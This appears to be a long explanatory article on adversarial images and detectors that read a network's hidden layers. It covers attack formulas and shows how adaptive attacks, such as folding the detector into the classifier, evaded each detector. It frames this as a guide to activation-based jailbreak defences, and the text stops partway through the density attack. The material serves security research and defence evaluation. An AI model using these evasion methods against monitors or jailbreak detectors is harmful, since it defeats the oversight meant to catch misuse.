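# Detecting adversarial images from a network's hidden layers: how the detectors were evaded, and what that predicts for activation-based jailbreak defences

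## Adversarial examples, detectors and what the attacker knows

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, usually too slightly for a person to notice, so that a machine-learning classifier gets it wrong. The best-known examples are photographs. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, which shows ordinary pictures that a well-known network, AlexNet, labelled "ostrich" after barely visible changes. Over the following years, researchers tried to make classifiers resist such images. When they had little success, many tried to detect and reject the images instead, often using the numbers the classifier computes on the way to its answer. These detectors mostly failed against attacks designed to evade them. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, evaded all ten that they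 tried.

The failure of the image detectors has become relevant again because of language models. A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to give help its developers trained it to refuse. Unlike an adversarial image, it need not resemble an innocent original. Some defences against jailbreaks read the model's activations or train the model to reshape them, which is close to what the image detectors did. How much does the detectors' failure predict about these defences?

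### Classifiers, activations and distances

An image classifier takes an image and returns one label from a fixed list. The image is represented by numbers between 0 and 1, one per pixel for grey images and three per pixel for colour. Work on detection often uses two small datasets, MNIST and CIFAR-10. MNIST has 70,000 grey images of handwritten digits, each 28 pixels by 28, or 784 numbers. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour images of ten kinds of object, each 32 pixels by 32, or 3,072 numbers. ImageNet, with 1,000 classes and much larger photographs, is a harder test.

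A neural network classifier computes an image's label in layers. Each layer multiplies the output of the previous layer by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of constants and, in most of the networks discussed here, replaces negative results with zero. Training sets the weights and constants. The layers between the input and the final scores are the hidden layers, and the numbers they produce for a given image are that image's activations. The last layer produces one raw score, called a logit, for each class, written $Z(x)_i$ for class $i$ on image $x$. The softmax function then turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to 1, by raising $e$ to the power of each logit and dividing by the total. People read these numbers as probabilities, and the classifier's label, $C(x)$, is the class with the highest probability.

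An altered image $x'$ is an adversarial example for $x$ if it lies close to $x$ and the classifier gives it a wrong label. The attack is untargeted if any wrong label will do and targeted if the attacker wants a particular one. "Close" needs a measure, and the size of the change under the chosen measure is the distortion. Two measures dominate:

$$\|x'-x\|_2=\sqrt{\sum_i (x'_i-x_i)^2}\qquad\qquad \|x'-x\|_\infty=\max_i |x'_i-x_i|$$

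The first, L2, is ordinary straight-line distance. The second, L-infinity, is the largest change to any single number. Suppose an attacker shifts all 3,072 numbers of a CIFAR-10 image by 0.01. The L-infinity distortion is 0.01, the L2 distortion is about 0.55, and nobody would see a difference. Changing one number from 0 to 1 gives a distortion of 1 under both measures and leaves a visible speck. Neither measure matches human perception exactly, as Carlini and Wagner (2016) acknowledge in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. But a small value under either usually means that two images look alike.

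Networks cope well with random noise, so it is surprising that such small changes matter. Szegedy and colleagues added noise to MNIST digits until people could hardly read them, and the classifier still got about half of them right. Adversarial changes roughly a sixteenth as strong brought its accuracy to zero. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) offers an explanation that needs only a weighted sum. Take a unit that sums $n$ pixel values multiplied by weights of average size $m$. If an attacker moves every pixel by $\epsilon$, upwards where the weight is positive and downwards where it is negative, the sum changes by $\epsilon m n$. This change grows with the number of pixels, even though no pixel moves by more than $\epsilon$. With $\epsilon = 0.01$ on a CIFAR-10 image, the sum shifts by about 31 times the average weight. Random noise has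 no such effect because its contributions to the sum mostly cancel out.

### The two standard attacks

Both standard attacks follow a gradient. When developers train a network, they compute how its error changes with each weight and adjust the weights to reduce the error. An attacker with a copy of the network can hold the weights fixed and compute how the error changes with each pixel. Adjusting the pixels to increase the error produces an adversarial example.

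Goodfellow and colleagues took a single step of this kind, moving every pixel by $\epsilon$ in whichever direction raises the error. They called it the fast gradient sign method. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, repeats the step many times at a smaller size. In the form used by Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, each step is

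$$x_{k+1}=\mathrm{Proj}\big(x_k+\alpha\cdot\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x_k,y))\big)$$

Here $x_k$ is the image after $k$ steps, $y$ is its correct label, and $L$ is the loss, a number that is large when the classifier is wrong. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives the slope of the loss for each pixel value, and the sign function keeps only the direction, up or down. The step size is $\alpha$. If a step moves a pixel more than $\epsilon$ from its value in the original image, Proj moves it back to that limit. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues allowed each pixel to change by up to 8 on a 0-to-255 scale, about 3% of the range, and trained their network on images made with seven steps of size 2.

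PGD starts from a random point within the budget. Mądry and colleagues restarted it 100,000 times on each of several images, and the runs ended at different altered images with very similar losses. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, so PGD became a common yardstick. The conjecture assumes that the gradients are useful to an attacker, and some later defences were built so that they were not.

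PGD fixes the budget and looks for the worst error within it. The L2 attack from Carlini and Wagner's 2016 paper works the other way round and looks for the smallest change that produces the label the attacker wants. It minimises

$$\|x'-x\|_2^2+c\cdot\ell(x'),\qquad \ell(x')=\max\Big(\max_{i\neq t}Z(x')_i-Z(x')_t,\;-\kappa\Big)$$

where $t$ is the target class. The first term is the squared L2 distortion. The second is a logit-margin loss, the highest score among the other classes minus the score of the target. Suppose the image shows a cat, the target is "truck", and the logits are 9 for cat and 4 for truck. The loss is 5. As the search changes the pixels the gap closes, and once truck is ahead the loss turns negative. It cannot fall below $-\kappa$, so a lead larger than $\kappa$ earns nothing more, and the distortion term then pulls the image back towards the original. Some implementations,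 among them the *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), a software library, add $\kappa$ to the difference and cut off at zero instead. That shifts the loss by a constant and leaves the attack as it was.

The constant $c$ sets the relative weight of the two terms. If it is too small, the search keeps distortion low but never changes the label, and if it is too large, the search changes the label with more distortion than necessary. The attack therefore tries a series of values to find the smallest that works. The loss uses logits because no single $c$ could suit the whole search with losses built on the softmax probabilities. For those losses, Carlini and Wagner measured slopes of about one millionth near the original image and about a half near the adversarial one. An attack can fail for a reason like this even on a network with many adversarial examples.

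In the same paper, the attack succeeded on every image tried in all three datasets. On CIFAR-10, with a randomly chosen target class, the average L2 distortion was 0.33. Spread evenly over the image, that would change each pixel's color values by about 1.5 on the 0-to-255 scale.

With $\kappa=0$ the search stops as soon as the target class is barely ahead. Carlini and Wagner call the result a low-confidence adversarial example. It sits just across the boundary between two labels, so a further slight change may push it back to the right label, as the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) points out. With a large $\kappa$ the target class leads by a wide margin, and the resulting high-confidence example survives more disturbance but requires more distortion.

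High confidence also helps an attacker who has no access to the real model. Adversarial examples often transfer: an image built to fool one network also fools another, even one trained on different data. Carlini and Wagner trained two MNIST classifiers on separate halves of the training images, attacked one and tested the resulting images on the other. The success rate rose steadily with $\kappa$ and reached nearly 100% at about 20. A detector that catches low-confidence examples may therefore be detecting little more than closeness to a decision boundary, and an attacker can move away from the boundary by raising $\kappa$.

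### From classifying to detecting

The natural defence is adversarial training, which means generating attacks against the network as it learns and training it to label them correctly. Goodfellow and colleagues did this on MNIST with their one-step attack, and the error rate on one-step adversarial images fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. But Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained this way with a large perturbation budget had no resistance to PGD. *SafetyNet* (2017), which proposes a detector, argues that adversarial training would need an unreasonable amount of data because images have so many dimensions. Carlini and Wagner wrote in 2017 that no defence had yet classified adversarial examples correctly, and they gave this difficulty as the reason researchers had turned to detection.

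Mądry and colleagues proposed training against PGD itself after most of those detectors had been published, and this did better. Their CIFAR-10 network correctly labelled 87.3% of unaltered images and 45.8% of images altered by a 20-step attack, a result they called "still far from satisfactory".

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (2021) defines a detector as a classifier with one extra output, "reject". The detector counts as robust on an image if it labels the untouched image correctly and, for every altered version within distance $\epsilon$, either rejects it or labels it correctly. Without the condition on untouched images, a detector could pass by rejecting everything. In theory this is a weaker requirement than robust classification, since a classifier that labelled every altered image correctly would meet it without ever rejecting one. Many detectors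 of 2016 and 2017 were add-ons to an ordinary classifier. For instance, the one that Jan Hendrik Metzen and colleagues describe in *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations* (2017) is a small network that branches off a layer of the classifier and outputs the probability that the input is adversarial.

### Three attackers

Whether a detector works depends on what the attacker knows. Carlini and Wagner's 2017 study tests every detector against three attackers.

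A zero-knowledge attacker does not know that a detector exists and attacks only the classifier, so the images are not designed to evade the detector. Any serious detector should pass this test, and one that fails it will also fail the harder ones.

The perfect-knowledge attacker has the weights of both the classifier and the detector, and looks for an image that fools both at once. The attacker's main task is to write a new loss that is lowest when the classifier gives the wrong label and the detector does not flag the image. A strong existing attack such as Carlini and Wagner's can then minimise this loss.

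The limited-knowledge attacker knows what kind of detector is in place and how it was trained, but has neither its weights nor its exact training data. This attacker trains a substitute detector on other data of similar size and quality, attacks the substitute with full access, and relies on the resulting adversarial examples to fool the real detector too. Carlini and Wagner ran this test only when the zero-knowledge attack failed and the perfect-knowledge attack succeeded. If the zero-knowledge attack works, the attacker doesn't need to know about the detector, and if the perfect-knowledge attack fails, an attacker who knows less will also fail.

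White-box access means that the attacker has the model's architecture, weights and gradients, while black-box access means that the attacker can only send inputs and see outputs. Carlini and Wagner's limited-knowledge attacker falls between the two, because this attacker still has the classifier when the detector is a separate model. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) uses "adaptive attack" to mean one designed specifically against a given defence. Perfect-knowledge and limited-knowledge attackers both mount adaptive attacks, but zero-knowledge attackers by definition do not.

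Carlini and Wagner defended the white-box assumption in 2016 as conservative and realistic, though it can seem unfair to the defender because few real attackers have a company's weights. They cited earlier work showing that an attacker with black-box access can train a substitute model and transfer attacks from it.

### Counting hits and false alarms

A detector's performance is measured by two rates. The true positive rate is the share of attacks that it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of legitimate inputs that it wrongly flags. Most detectors give each input a score and flag those beyond a threshold, so their builders can move the threshold to catch more attacks, but this also raises the false positive rate. If a detector flags every input, both rates are 100%.

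The share of a detector's alarms that are real depends on how rare attacks are. Suppose a system receives 1,000,000 inputs, 100 of them attacks, and its detector has a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%. It flags 90 attacks and 9,999 of the 999,900 legitimate inputs, so fewer than 1% of its alarms are real. For half the alarms to be real, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.009% with no loss of true positives.

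Overall accuracy does not reflect any of this. The detector in the example classifies 99.0% of inputs correctly, while a detector that never flags anything classifies 99.99% correctly. Carlini and Wagner therefore ask researchers to report both the true positive and false positive rates, or at least the true positive rate at a false positive rate of 1%. That figure makes detectors comparable, but as the example shows, a 1% false positive rate can be far too high for a busy system.

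The false positive rate can also be trusted more after the test than the true positive rate, because it depends on legitimate users, who are not trying to change it. The true positive rate depends on the attacks the testers used. A detector that flags 90% of the images made by someone unaware of it may flag none of those made by someone who has its weights.

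## The case for detecting adversarial images from hidden layers

Detectors built between 2016 and 2019 were based on the expectation that adversarial images might produce unusual activations in a network's hidden layers. An attacker picks changes that a person will not notice and that produce a confident wrong label, and the effect on the hidden layers is only a by-product. If a picture of a cat is classified as "truck", its activations must at some point stop resembling a cat's and start resembling a truck's, and in between they may not resemble those of any real photograph.

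Li and Li (2016), in *Adversarial Examples Detection in Deep Networks with Convolutional Filter Statistics*, found signs of this in networks trained on ImageNet. Ordinary images had on average about one class with a logit above 20, but only about one adversarial image in a hundred had any. This difference didn't show in the softmax probabilities, which depend only on the gaps between logits. A top logit of 10 with the other 999 classes at zero gives a probability of about 96%, while a top logit of 25 with one rival at 23 gives only 88%. The attacks had lowered the scores of all classes, but lowered the wrong label's rivals most, so a weak score gave more than 90% confidence.

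Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017) put the expectation in geometric terms in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*. An MNIST digit is a point in a 784-dimensional space, where nearly every other point is meaningless speckle. Handwritten sevens differ in slant, thickness and a few other ways, so they should occupy only a thin, curved surface, called a manifold. Moving along such surfaces turns one plausible digit into another. Because a person still sees the same seven after an adversarial change, Feinman and colleagues inferred that the change must push the image off the surface. They expected these surfaces to be simpler in a network's deeper layers than among raw pixels, so they took their measurements there.

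Most of the papers report a detector's performance as an AUC, the area under the curve of its true positive rate against its false positive rate. The AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen attack gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen legitimate image, so guessing gives 50% and perfect separation 100%. An AUC can overstate how useful a detector is, because it averages over all thresholds, including many that would flag far too many legitimate images. For example, if the scores of attacks and of legitimate images follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUC of 95% catches only half the attacks at a false positive rate of 1%.

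### Training a classifier on the activations

The most direct design is to collect activations from both kinds of image and train a second classifier to tell them apart. In *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, Metzen and colleagues began with a 32-layer CIFAR-10 classifier that labelled 91.3% of test images correctly. It was a residual network, in which each block of layers adds its output to its own input. They attacked every training image, froze the classifier's weights, and trained their small side network on the activations of one layer. If $p(x)$ is its output for image $x$, training minimises

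$$-a\log p(x)-(1-a)\log\big(1-p(x)\big)$$

where $a$ is 1 for an altered image and 0 for an original. The penalty is large when the network confidently gives the wrong answer.

Detectors usually worked best when attached to a middle layer, where the classifier has extracted fairly abstract features but still keeps the image's full spatial resolution. A later layer worked better against DeepFool, an attack that repeatedly steps towards the nearest decision boundary. Metzen and colleagues tested on equal numbers of original and altered images, so guessing would be 50% accurate. Their detectors were more than 80% accurate on every attack that cut the classifier's accuracy below 30%, and more than 90% accurate on every attack that cut it below 10%.

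On a ten-class subset of ImageNet, detection accuracy was at least 85% in all settings but one, where the detector did no better than chance. The problem there was in training, since a detector trained on the same attack with three times the distortion recognised the weaker version 78% of the time. Detectors generally worked on attacks weaker than those they were trained on, but less well on stronger ones.

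Metzen and colleagues attributed their detector's success to regularity in the changes that attacks make to images. Many different small changes will fool a classifier on a given image, and if attacks produced them haphazardly, a small detector could not generalise to new images. This explanation rests on the attacks they tried, and another attacker could choose different changes. Feinman and colleagues objected that the attacks generated for training cover an unknown share of the possible ones.

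Li and Li also trained a classifier, but on simple statistics of the activations. They used principal component analysis, which ranks directions by how much a set of vectors varies along them, on late-layer activations from 50,000 ordinary ImageNet images and 4,000 adversarial ones. The two groups were indistinguishable along the top two directions. But some adversarial images lay 5 or 10 standard deviations from the average along directions far down the ranking, where ordinary images hardly vary.

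A classifier built on those low-ranked directions separated adversarial images from normal ones with more than 99% accuracy. Li and Li abandoned it because the directions have almost no effect on the label, so an attacker who knew about the defence could remove the traces there and the image would still be misclassified.

Their published detector uses the convolutional layers instead. Such a layer slides a set of small filters across the image and produces one number per filter at each position. Li and Li treated the $n$ positions of a single image as $n$ samples from a distribution, so that one image yields statistics of its own. For each position $p$ they took the vector of filter outputs $a_p$ and computed

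$$z_p=\frac{W^\top(a_p-e)}{s},\qquad v=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{p=1}^{n}|z_p|$$

where $e$ is the average over ordinary images, the columns of $W$ are the principal directions, and $s$ is the standard deviation along each direction. The division and the absolute value apply to each component separately. The vector $v$ records how far the image's activations typically stray in each direction. To it Li and Li added each filter's minimum, maximum and quartiles.

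These statistics feed a cascade of support vector machines, classifiers that here separate two groups with a flat boundary. The first uses statistics from the first convolutional layer and releases any image it scores as clearly ordinary. Each later stage adds the next layer's statistics and examines only the images that remain. The detector flags an image only if no stage releases it, so the fractions kept at each stage multiply. On AlexNet, Li and Li set each stage's threshold to keep 97% of attacks, so five stages together keep about 86%. If each stage kept half of the legitimate images, only 3% of them would remain at the end.

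Li and Li trained the cascade on adversarial images made with L-BFGS, the attack in the 2013 paper that named adversarial examples. On AlexNet, single layers gave accuracies between 57.5% and 79%, and the cascade reached 83.4%, with an AUC of 90.7%. On VGG-16, a deeper network, the cascade's accuracy was 90.7%. It also correctly classified 97.3% of a test set that mixed ordinary photographs with abstract patterns generated by an evolutionary search to fool AlexNet, although it had never trained on such patterns. The patterns were an easy case because they look nothing like photographs.

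In a side experiment that bears on later detectors, Li and Li found that slightly blurring adversarial images undid much of the attacks' effect. They replaced each pixel with the average of the 3-by-3 square around it. The share of images whose correct label was among the network's top five guesses rose from almost none to 73.0%, compared with 86.5% for unaltered images.

### Measuring distance from the training data

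Feinman and colleagues wanted signals that did not come from any particular attack. The first is a density estimate. Let $\phi(x)$ be the activations of the last hidden layer for image $x$, let $t$ be the label the classifier gives it, and let $X_t$ be the training images of that class. The estimate, up to a constant factor, is

$$\hat K(x)=\sum_{x_i\in X_t}\exp\!\left(-\frac{\|\phi(x)-\phi(x_i)\|^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

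Each training image adds an amount to the density estimate that shrinks with distance. One at distance $\sigma$ adds about 0.37, and one at three times that distance adds about 0.0001. A real truck should have many trucks nearby and a high estimate, while a cat that the classifier labels "truck" should have few. Feinman and colleagues tracked the estimate during an iterative attack on a handful of MNIST digits. The density for the original class fell, the density for the wrong class rose, and the two usually crossed near the step at which the label changed.

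The estimate works poorly for an adversarial image that lies very close to the wrong class's surface. For such cases Feinman and colleagues added an uncertainty measure built on dropout, a training technique that switches off randomly chosen hidden units at each step. Dropout normally stops once training is over. They left it on and ran each image through the network 50 times, with different units missing each time. If $\hat y_j$ is the vector of class probabilities on run $j$ and $\bar y$ is the average over all $T$ runs, the uncertainty is

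$$U(x)=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T}\hat y_j^\top\hat y_j-\bar y^\top\bar y$$

If all runs agree, $U$ is zero. Suppose instead that there are two classes, and half the runs give probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 while the other half give 0.1 and 0.9. The first term is 0.82 and the second is 0.5, so $U$ is 0.32.

The usefulness of the uncertainty measure depended on how far the attack went. When an iterative attack on CIFAR-10 stopped as soon as the label changed, 83.4% of the altered images had higher uncertainty than their originals. When the attack continued well past the decision boundary, only 4.0% did, because the network's predictions were steadier for images deep inside the wrong class's region than for real photographs. Density made up for this, since 98.8% of these images had lower density than their originals.

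Feinman and colleagues trained a simple classifier on examples of the attacks to combine the two signals. It had an AUC of 92.6% on MNIST, 85.5% on CIFAR-10 and 90.2% on SVHN, a dataset of house-number digits. The legitimate images in these tests included copies with random noise as large as the adversarial changes, so the detector could not succeed just by flagging every altered image. Under the bell-curve assumption, though, an AUC of 85.5% means catching about a fifth of attacks at a 1% false positive rate.

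Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, argued that density can miss what is odd about an adversarial image. Two points can have equally many neighbours at the same average distance although the neighbours of one lie along a line and those of the other spread in all directions. Their alternative measures how quickly neighbours accumulate with distance. Doubling the radius around a point doubles the number of neighbours if the data lie along a line, quadruples it if they fill a plane, and multiplies it by $2^m$ in $m$ dimensions. Ma and colleagues estimated this local intrinsic dimensionality, or LID, from the distances $r_1,\dots,r_k$ to the $k$ nearest neighbours:

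$$\widehat{\mathrm{LID}}(x)=\frac{k}{\log(r_k/r_1)+\log(r_k/r_2)+\dots+\log(r_k/r_k)}$$

If the logarithms average 0.5, the estimate is 2. If most neighbours are almost as far away as the farthest, the logarithms average perhaps 0.1 and the estimate is 10.

Real images vary in relatively few ways, but an attacker can change every pixel independently. Ma and colleagues therefore expected an adversarial image to sit just off the surface of real images, with neighbours from several classes spread over many directions. This would give it a high local intrinsic dimensionality (LID). To test an image, they compared it with 100 legitimate training images, computed its LID from the nearest 20 or 30 at each layer, and fed the results to a simple classifier. Their CIFAR-10 network gave 26 LID values per image. The adversarial images stood out mainly in the last few layers.

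Against Carlini and Wagner's optimisation attack on CIFAR-10, the LID detector had an AUC of 98.9%, compared with 93.8% for Ma and colleagues' version of Feinman's two signals. Its AUC against the one-step attack was lower, at 82.4%. When Ma and colleagues trained the detector only on images from the one-step attack, it still had an AUC of 93.3% on the optimisation attack. They took this as evidence that different attacks lead to regions with similar geometry. However, they ran all the attacks with default settings and left variations such as higher confidence to future work.

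Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, went back to distance, with a better ruler. They modelled each class's activations as a bell-shaped cloud. For each class $c$ they computed the average activation vector $\mu_c$ over the training images, and for all classes together a single covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how widely activations spread in each direction. An image's score is

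$$M(x)=\max_c\;-\big(\phi(x)-\mu_c\big)^\top\Sigma^{-1}\big(\phi(x)-\mu_c\big)$$

This score is minus the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class average. Unlike straight-line distance, Mahalanobis distance measures a deviation relative to how much activations typically vary in that direction. Suppose activations typically vary by 10 along one direction and by 0.1 along another. A deviation of 1 adds 0.01 to the squared distance in the first direction and 100 in the second. An image's activations can therefore be close to a class average in straight-line distance and still be very unusual for that class.

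The bell-shaped model has some justification, because a classifier that assumes such clouds with a shared covariance has the same mathematical form as a softmax classifier. Labelling images by the nearest class average, in Mahalanobis distance, was also about as accurate as the original network. Lee and colleagues refined the score by changing each image slightly to raise its score, which widened the gap between normal and abnormal images, and by combining scores from several layers with weights learned from examples.

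On a CIFAR-10 residual network, the detector's AUC was 99.9% against the one-step attack, 91.6% against DeepFool and 95.8% against Carlini and Wagner's attack. Lee and colleagues also ran the LID detector on this network. Its AUC against Carlini and Wagner's attack was only 82.2%, nearly 17 points below the figure Ma and colleagues had reported on their own network. The networks and attack settings differed, so both figures may be correct, but an AUC measured in one set-up was evidently a poor predictor of the AUC in another.

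### Disturbing the image

Li and Li had shown with their blur that a mild disturbance can undo an attack. Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *The Odds are Odd*, used this fragility to detect adversarial images. They reasoned that an attack tunes its pixel changes closely to one image, so random noise disrupts the tuning and the logits drift back towards the true class. Noise should move a natural photograph's logits in no particular direction, because there is no such tuning to disrupt.

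For an image that the classifier labels $y$, and for each other class $z$, Roth and colleagues computed the gap $D_{y,z}(x)=Z(x)_z-Z(x)_y$ and measured how it shifts when they add random noise $\eta$:

$$g_{y,z}(x)=\frac{\mathbb{E}_\eta\big[D_{y,z}(x+\eta)-D_{y,z}(x)\big]-\mu_{y,z}}{s_{y,z}}$$

Here $\mathbb{E}_\eta$ is the average over many noise samples, and $\mu_{y,z}$ and $s_{y,z}$ are the mean and standard deviation of the same shift on legitimate training images of class $y$. The detector flags the image if $g_{y,z}(x)$ reaches a threshold for any class $z$, and Roth and colleagues set the thresholds to keep false positives at about 1%. Suppose the network labels an image "truck", with logits of 9 for truck and 7 for cat, so the cat logit minus the truck logit is −2. With noise, the logits average 7.5 for truck and 8 for cat, so the difference becomes 0.5, a shift of 2.5. If real trucks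 shift by 0.2 on average with a standard deviation of 0.5, the score is 4.6, far outside the normal range. The high score for cat also makes "cat" the likely true label.

The test needs only logits, but it effectively tests the last hidden layer. Each logit is a weighted sum of that layer's activations, so $g$ measures whether noise moves those activations in the direction that separates the current label from another class.

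Roth and colleagues tested mainly against PGD, with a budget just large enough to fool the classifier on almost every image (8 on the 0-to-255 scale for CIFAR-10 and 2 for ImageNet). PGD cut the accuracy of their best CIFAR-10 network from 96.2% to 2.6%. The test caught 99% of the altered images with a false positive rate below 1%, and on ImageNet it caught 99% with a false positive rate of 1%. After correction, the CIFAR-10 classifier labelled 92% of the adversarial images correctly. Varying the number of PGD steps between 10 and 1,000 made almost no difference. These were the strongest claims for any of the six detectors, and they were made at a fixed, low false positive rate. A high AUC does not guarantee good detection at such a rate.

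### What the authors tried against their own detectors

Feinman et al. and Lee et al. tested their detectors on standard attacks aimed at the classifier alone, so their results cover only the zero-knowledge attacker.

Li and Li ran no adaptive attack either, but they argued that one would be hard to mount because the cascade's maxima, percentiles and yes-or-no decisions give an attacker no usable gradient. In their experience, gradient-free search could handle at most several hundred variables, and a colour image for AlexNet has about 155,000. Their argument is about how hard it is to find images that evade the cascade, and it gives no reason to think that none exist.

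Metzen and colleagues did build an attack on classifier and detector together. It follows the gradients of both to increase a weighted sum of their losses,

$$(1-\lambda)\,J_{\text{cls}}(x,y)+\lambda\,J_{\text{det}}(x,1)$$

where $J_{\text{cls}}$ is large when the classifier gets the label $y$ wrong and $J_{\text{det}}$ is large when the detector takes an altered image for an original. With $\lambda$ at 0.3 or 0.4, detection fell close to chance while the classifier's accuracy stayed below 30%. Metzen and colleagues then retrained the detector against such attacks and reported more than 70% accuracy for every $\lambda$, though Carlini and Wagner later evaded the original design with changes too small to see.

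Ma and colleagues reported the most striking result. They took Carlini and Wagner's optimisation attack, added the image's LID to the quantity it minimises, and ran it on 1,000 images from each dataset with full access to the network:

$$\|x'-x\|_2^2+\alpha\cdot\big(\ell(x')+\ell(\mathrm{LID}(x'))\big)$$

The attack failed on 100% of MNIST images, 95.7% of CIFAR-10 images and 97.2% of SVHN images when the detector used LID only at the layer just before the softmax. It failed on 100% of images in all three datasets when the detector used LID at every layer.

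The zero is weaker evidence than it looks, because the attack lowered LID only at the layer before the softmax, even when the detector was reading all of them. Nobody had yet tested an attack on every layer the detector used. Even when the detector read only that one layer, the attack may have failed because few images evade the detector, or because the search was bad at finding them. Two months later, *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality for Characterizing the Subspaces* (Lu, Chen and Yu, 2018) reported that LID was ineffective on adversarial images crafted on a different network, which requires no knowledge of the detector.

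Roth and colleagues also designed attacks against their own test, and claimed that even an attacker who knew about the test could not evade it. That claim depended on all adversarial images being fragile under noise, but they had posited this fragility only for images produced by common attacks. *Are Odds Really Odd?* (2019) describes a way to evade the test, and Tramèr and colleagues called it a common misconception that the peculiarities of standard attacks can expose all adversarial examples.

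## How attackers who knew the detector evaded it

The evidence for the detectors came from comparing real images with the output of a few standard attacks, and each attack's procedure gives its images distinctive features. PGD keeps raising the classifier's error until its steps run out, so its images tend to be misclassified with extreme confidence. Carlini and Wagner's attack, with $\kappa$ set to zero, produces images close to a decision boundary. A detector might respond to either feature, but an adversarial example needs neither. If the abnormalities that detectors picked up came from the attacks' procedures, an attacker who knew what a detector measured could search for adversarial examples without them.

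In 2017, Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors from seven papers against attackers who knew the detector. Only three use hidden layers: Metzen's side network, Li and Li's cascade and Feinman's density estimate. Feinman's dropout measure uses only the network's outputs, and the other six work from the image, for instance by blurring it or computing statistics on its pixels. The study is therefore weaker evidence about hidden layers than one would expect from a test of ten detectors. Carlini and Wagner also had to rebuild seven of the detectors because the designers had not released their code.

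### Strong attacks by someone unaware of the detector

Six of the ten detectors did much worse than their designers had reported when tested against a stronger attack on the classifier, even though that attack was not designed to evade the detectors. Carlini and Wagner's copy of Metzen's detector caught 99% of the images from two simple attacks, the fast gradient sign method and JSMA, which changes a few influential pixels. Against Carlini and Wagner's own attack, the best version they could train caught 81%, with a false positive rate of 28%.

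Li and Li's cascade fared worse. Its first stage caught 62% of attacks with 37% false positives on MNIST, and 56% with 40% false positives on CIFAR-10. Carlini and Wagner put the full cascade's false positive rate at 92% and 98% respectively, assuming that an image fails if any stage flags it. In Li and Li's own design, an image fails only if every stage flags it. Under that rule, five such stages acting independently at the MNIST rates would flag under 1% of legitimate images but only about 9% of attacks, so the detector is weak either way.

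Feinman's density estimate is the most direct example of how a sign that an image is adversarial can depend on the attack. On CIFAR-10, Feinman and colleagues found low density in images that an attack had pushed well past the decision boundary. Carlini and Wagner instead looked for the closest adversarial example to each CIFAR-10 image, and 80% of the time it had a higher density than the original. A detector that flags low density cannot work on such images, though it still worked on MNIST.

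In one case, the detectable difference came from the dataset. In *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images* (2017), Hendrycks and Gimpel applied principal component analysis to pixels and found that adversarial images put unusual weight on the directions along which real images hardly vary. Carlini and Wagner reproduced this on MNIST and traced it to the border pixels, which are almost always exactly zero in real images, while a typical attack makes some of them slightly positive. They found no detectable difference on CIFAR-10, whose images have no blank border. An attacker on MNIST can leave the border alone, or change the image only along the directions in which real images vary most, and Carlini and Wagner found adversarial examples of that kind.

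Dropout did best in this round, catching 75% of the attacks on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10.

### Merging classifier and detector into one function

The simplest case for an attacker who knows about the detector is a single network that both classifies and detects. Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues, in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples* (2017), retrained the classifier with an extra class for adversarial images. Carlini and Wagner ran their usual attack on the retrained network, targeting one of the original classes, and it succeeded every time. The average L2 distortion on MNIST rose from 2.05 to 2.26.

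Gong, Wang and Ku, in *Adversarial and Clean Data Are Not Twins* (2017), left the classifier alone and trained a separate network to recognise attacks. Carlini and Wagner turned the pair back into a single classifier. Let $Z_F(x)$ be the classifier's logits for its $N$ classes, and let $Z_D(x)$ be the detector's score, which is positive when the detector flags the image. They defined

$$G(x)_i=\begin{cases}Z_F(x)_i & \text{if } i\le N\\[2pt] \big(Z_D(x)+1\big)\cdot\max_j Z_F(x)_j & \text{if } i=N+1\end{cases}$$

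Suppose the logits are 5 for cat, 3 for truck and 1 for ship, and the detector's score is 0.4. The additional "adversarial" class gets $1.4\times5=7$, the highest score, so $G$ labels the image adversarial. If the detector's score is −0.4, the additional class gets $0.6\times5=3$. Cat then has the highest score, so $G$ labels the image a cat. As long as the highest logit is positive, the additional class has the highest score exactly when the detector flags the image.

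The attacker can now treat $G$ as an ordinary classifier and use the logit-margin loss on it. If the target is "truck", with a logit of 3, and the detector's score is 0.4, truck trails the additional class by 4, so the search first lowers the detector's score. Once that score has fallen to −0.4, cat is the highest class and leads truck by 2, so the search starts raising truck relative to cat. If it reaches an image with logits of 6 for truck and 4 for cat and a detector score of −0.1, the additional class has a logit of 5.4. Truck is now the highest class, so the classifier mislabels the image and the detector does not flag it.

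Multiplying by the highest logit puts the detector's score on the same scale as the logits and keeps $G$ close to linear, so a single value of $c$ can work throughout the search.

With $G$, the attack succeeded on every image against Gong's detector, at an average distortion of 2.31. It also completely defeated Metzen's detector, which reads activations, with the average distortion on CIFAR-10 rising from 0.169 to 0.227. Spread evenly over the image, a distortion of 0.227 changes each colour value by about 1 on the 0-to-255 scale, which is far too small to see.

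### Density and dropout

Carlini and Wagner attacked the density estimate on MNIST, where it had held, by adding a second loss to their usual one:

$$\|x'-x\|_2^2+c\cdot\big(\ell(x')+\ell_2(x')\big),\qquad \ell_2(x')=\max\big(-\log \hat K(x')-\epsilon,\;0\big)$$

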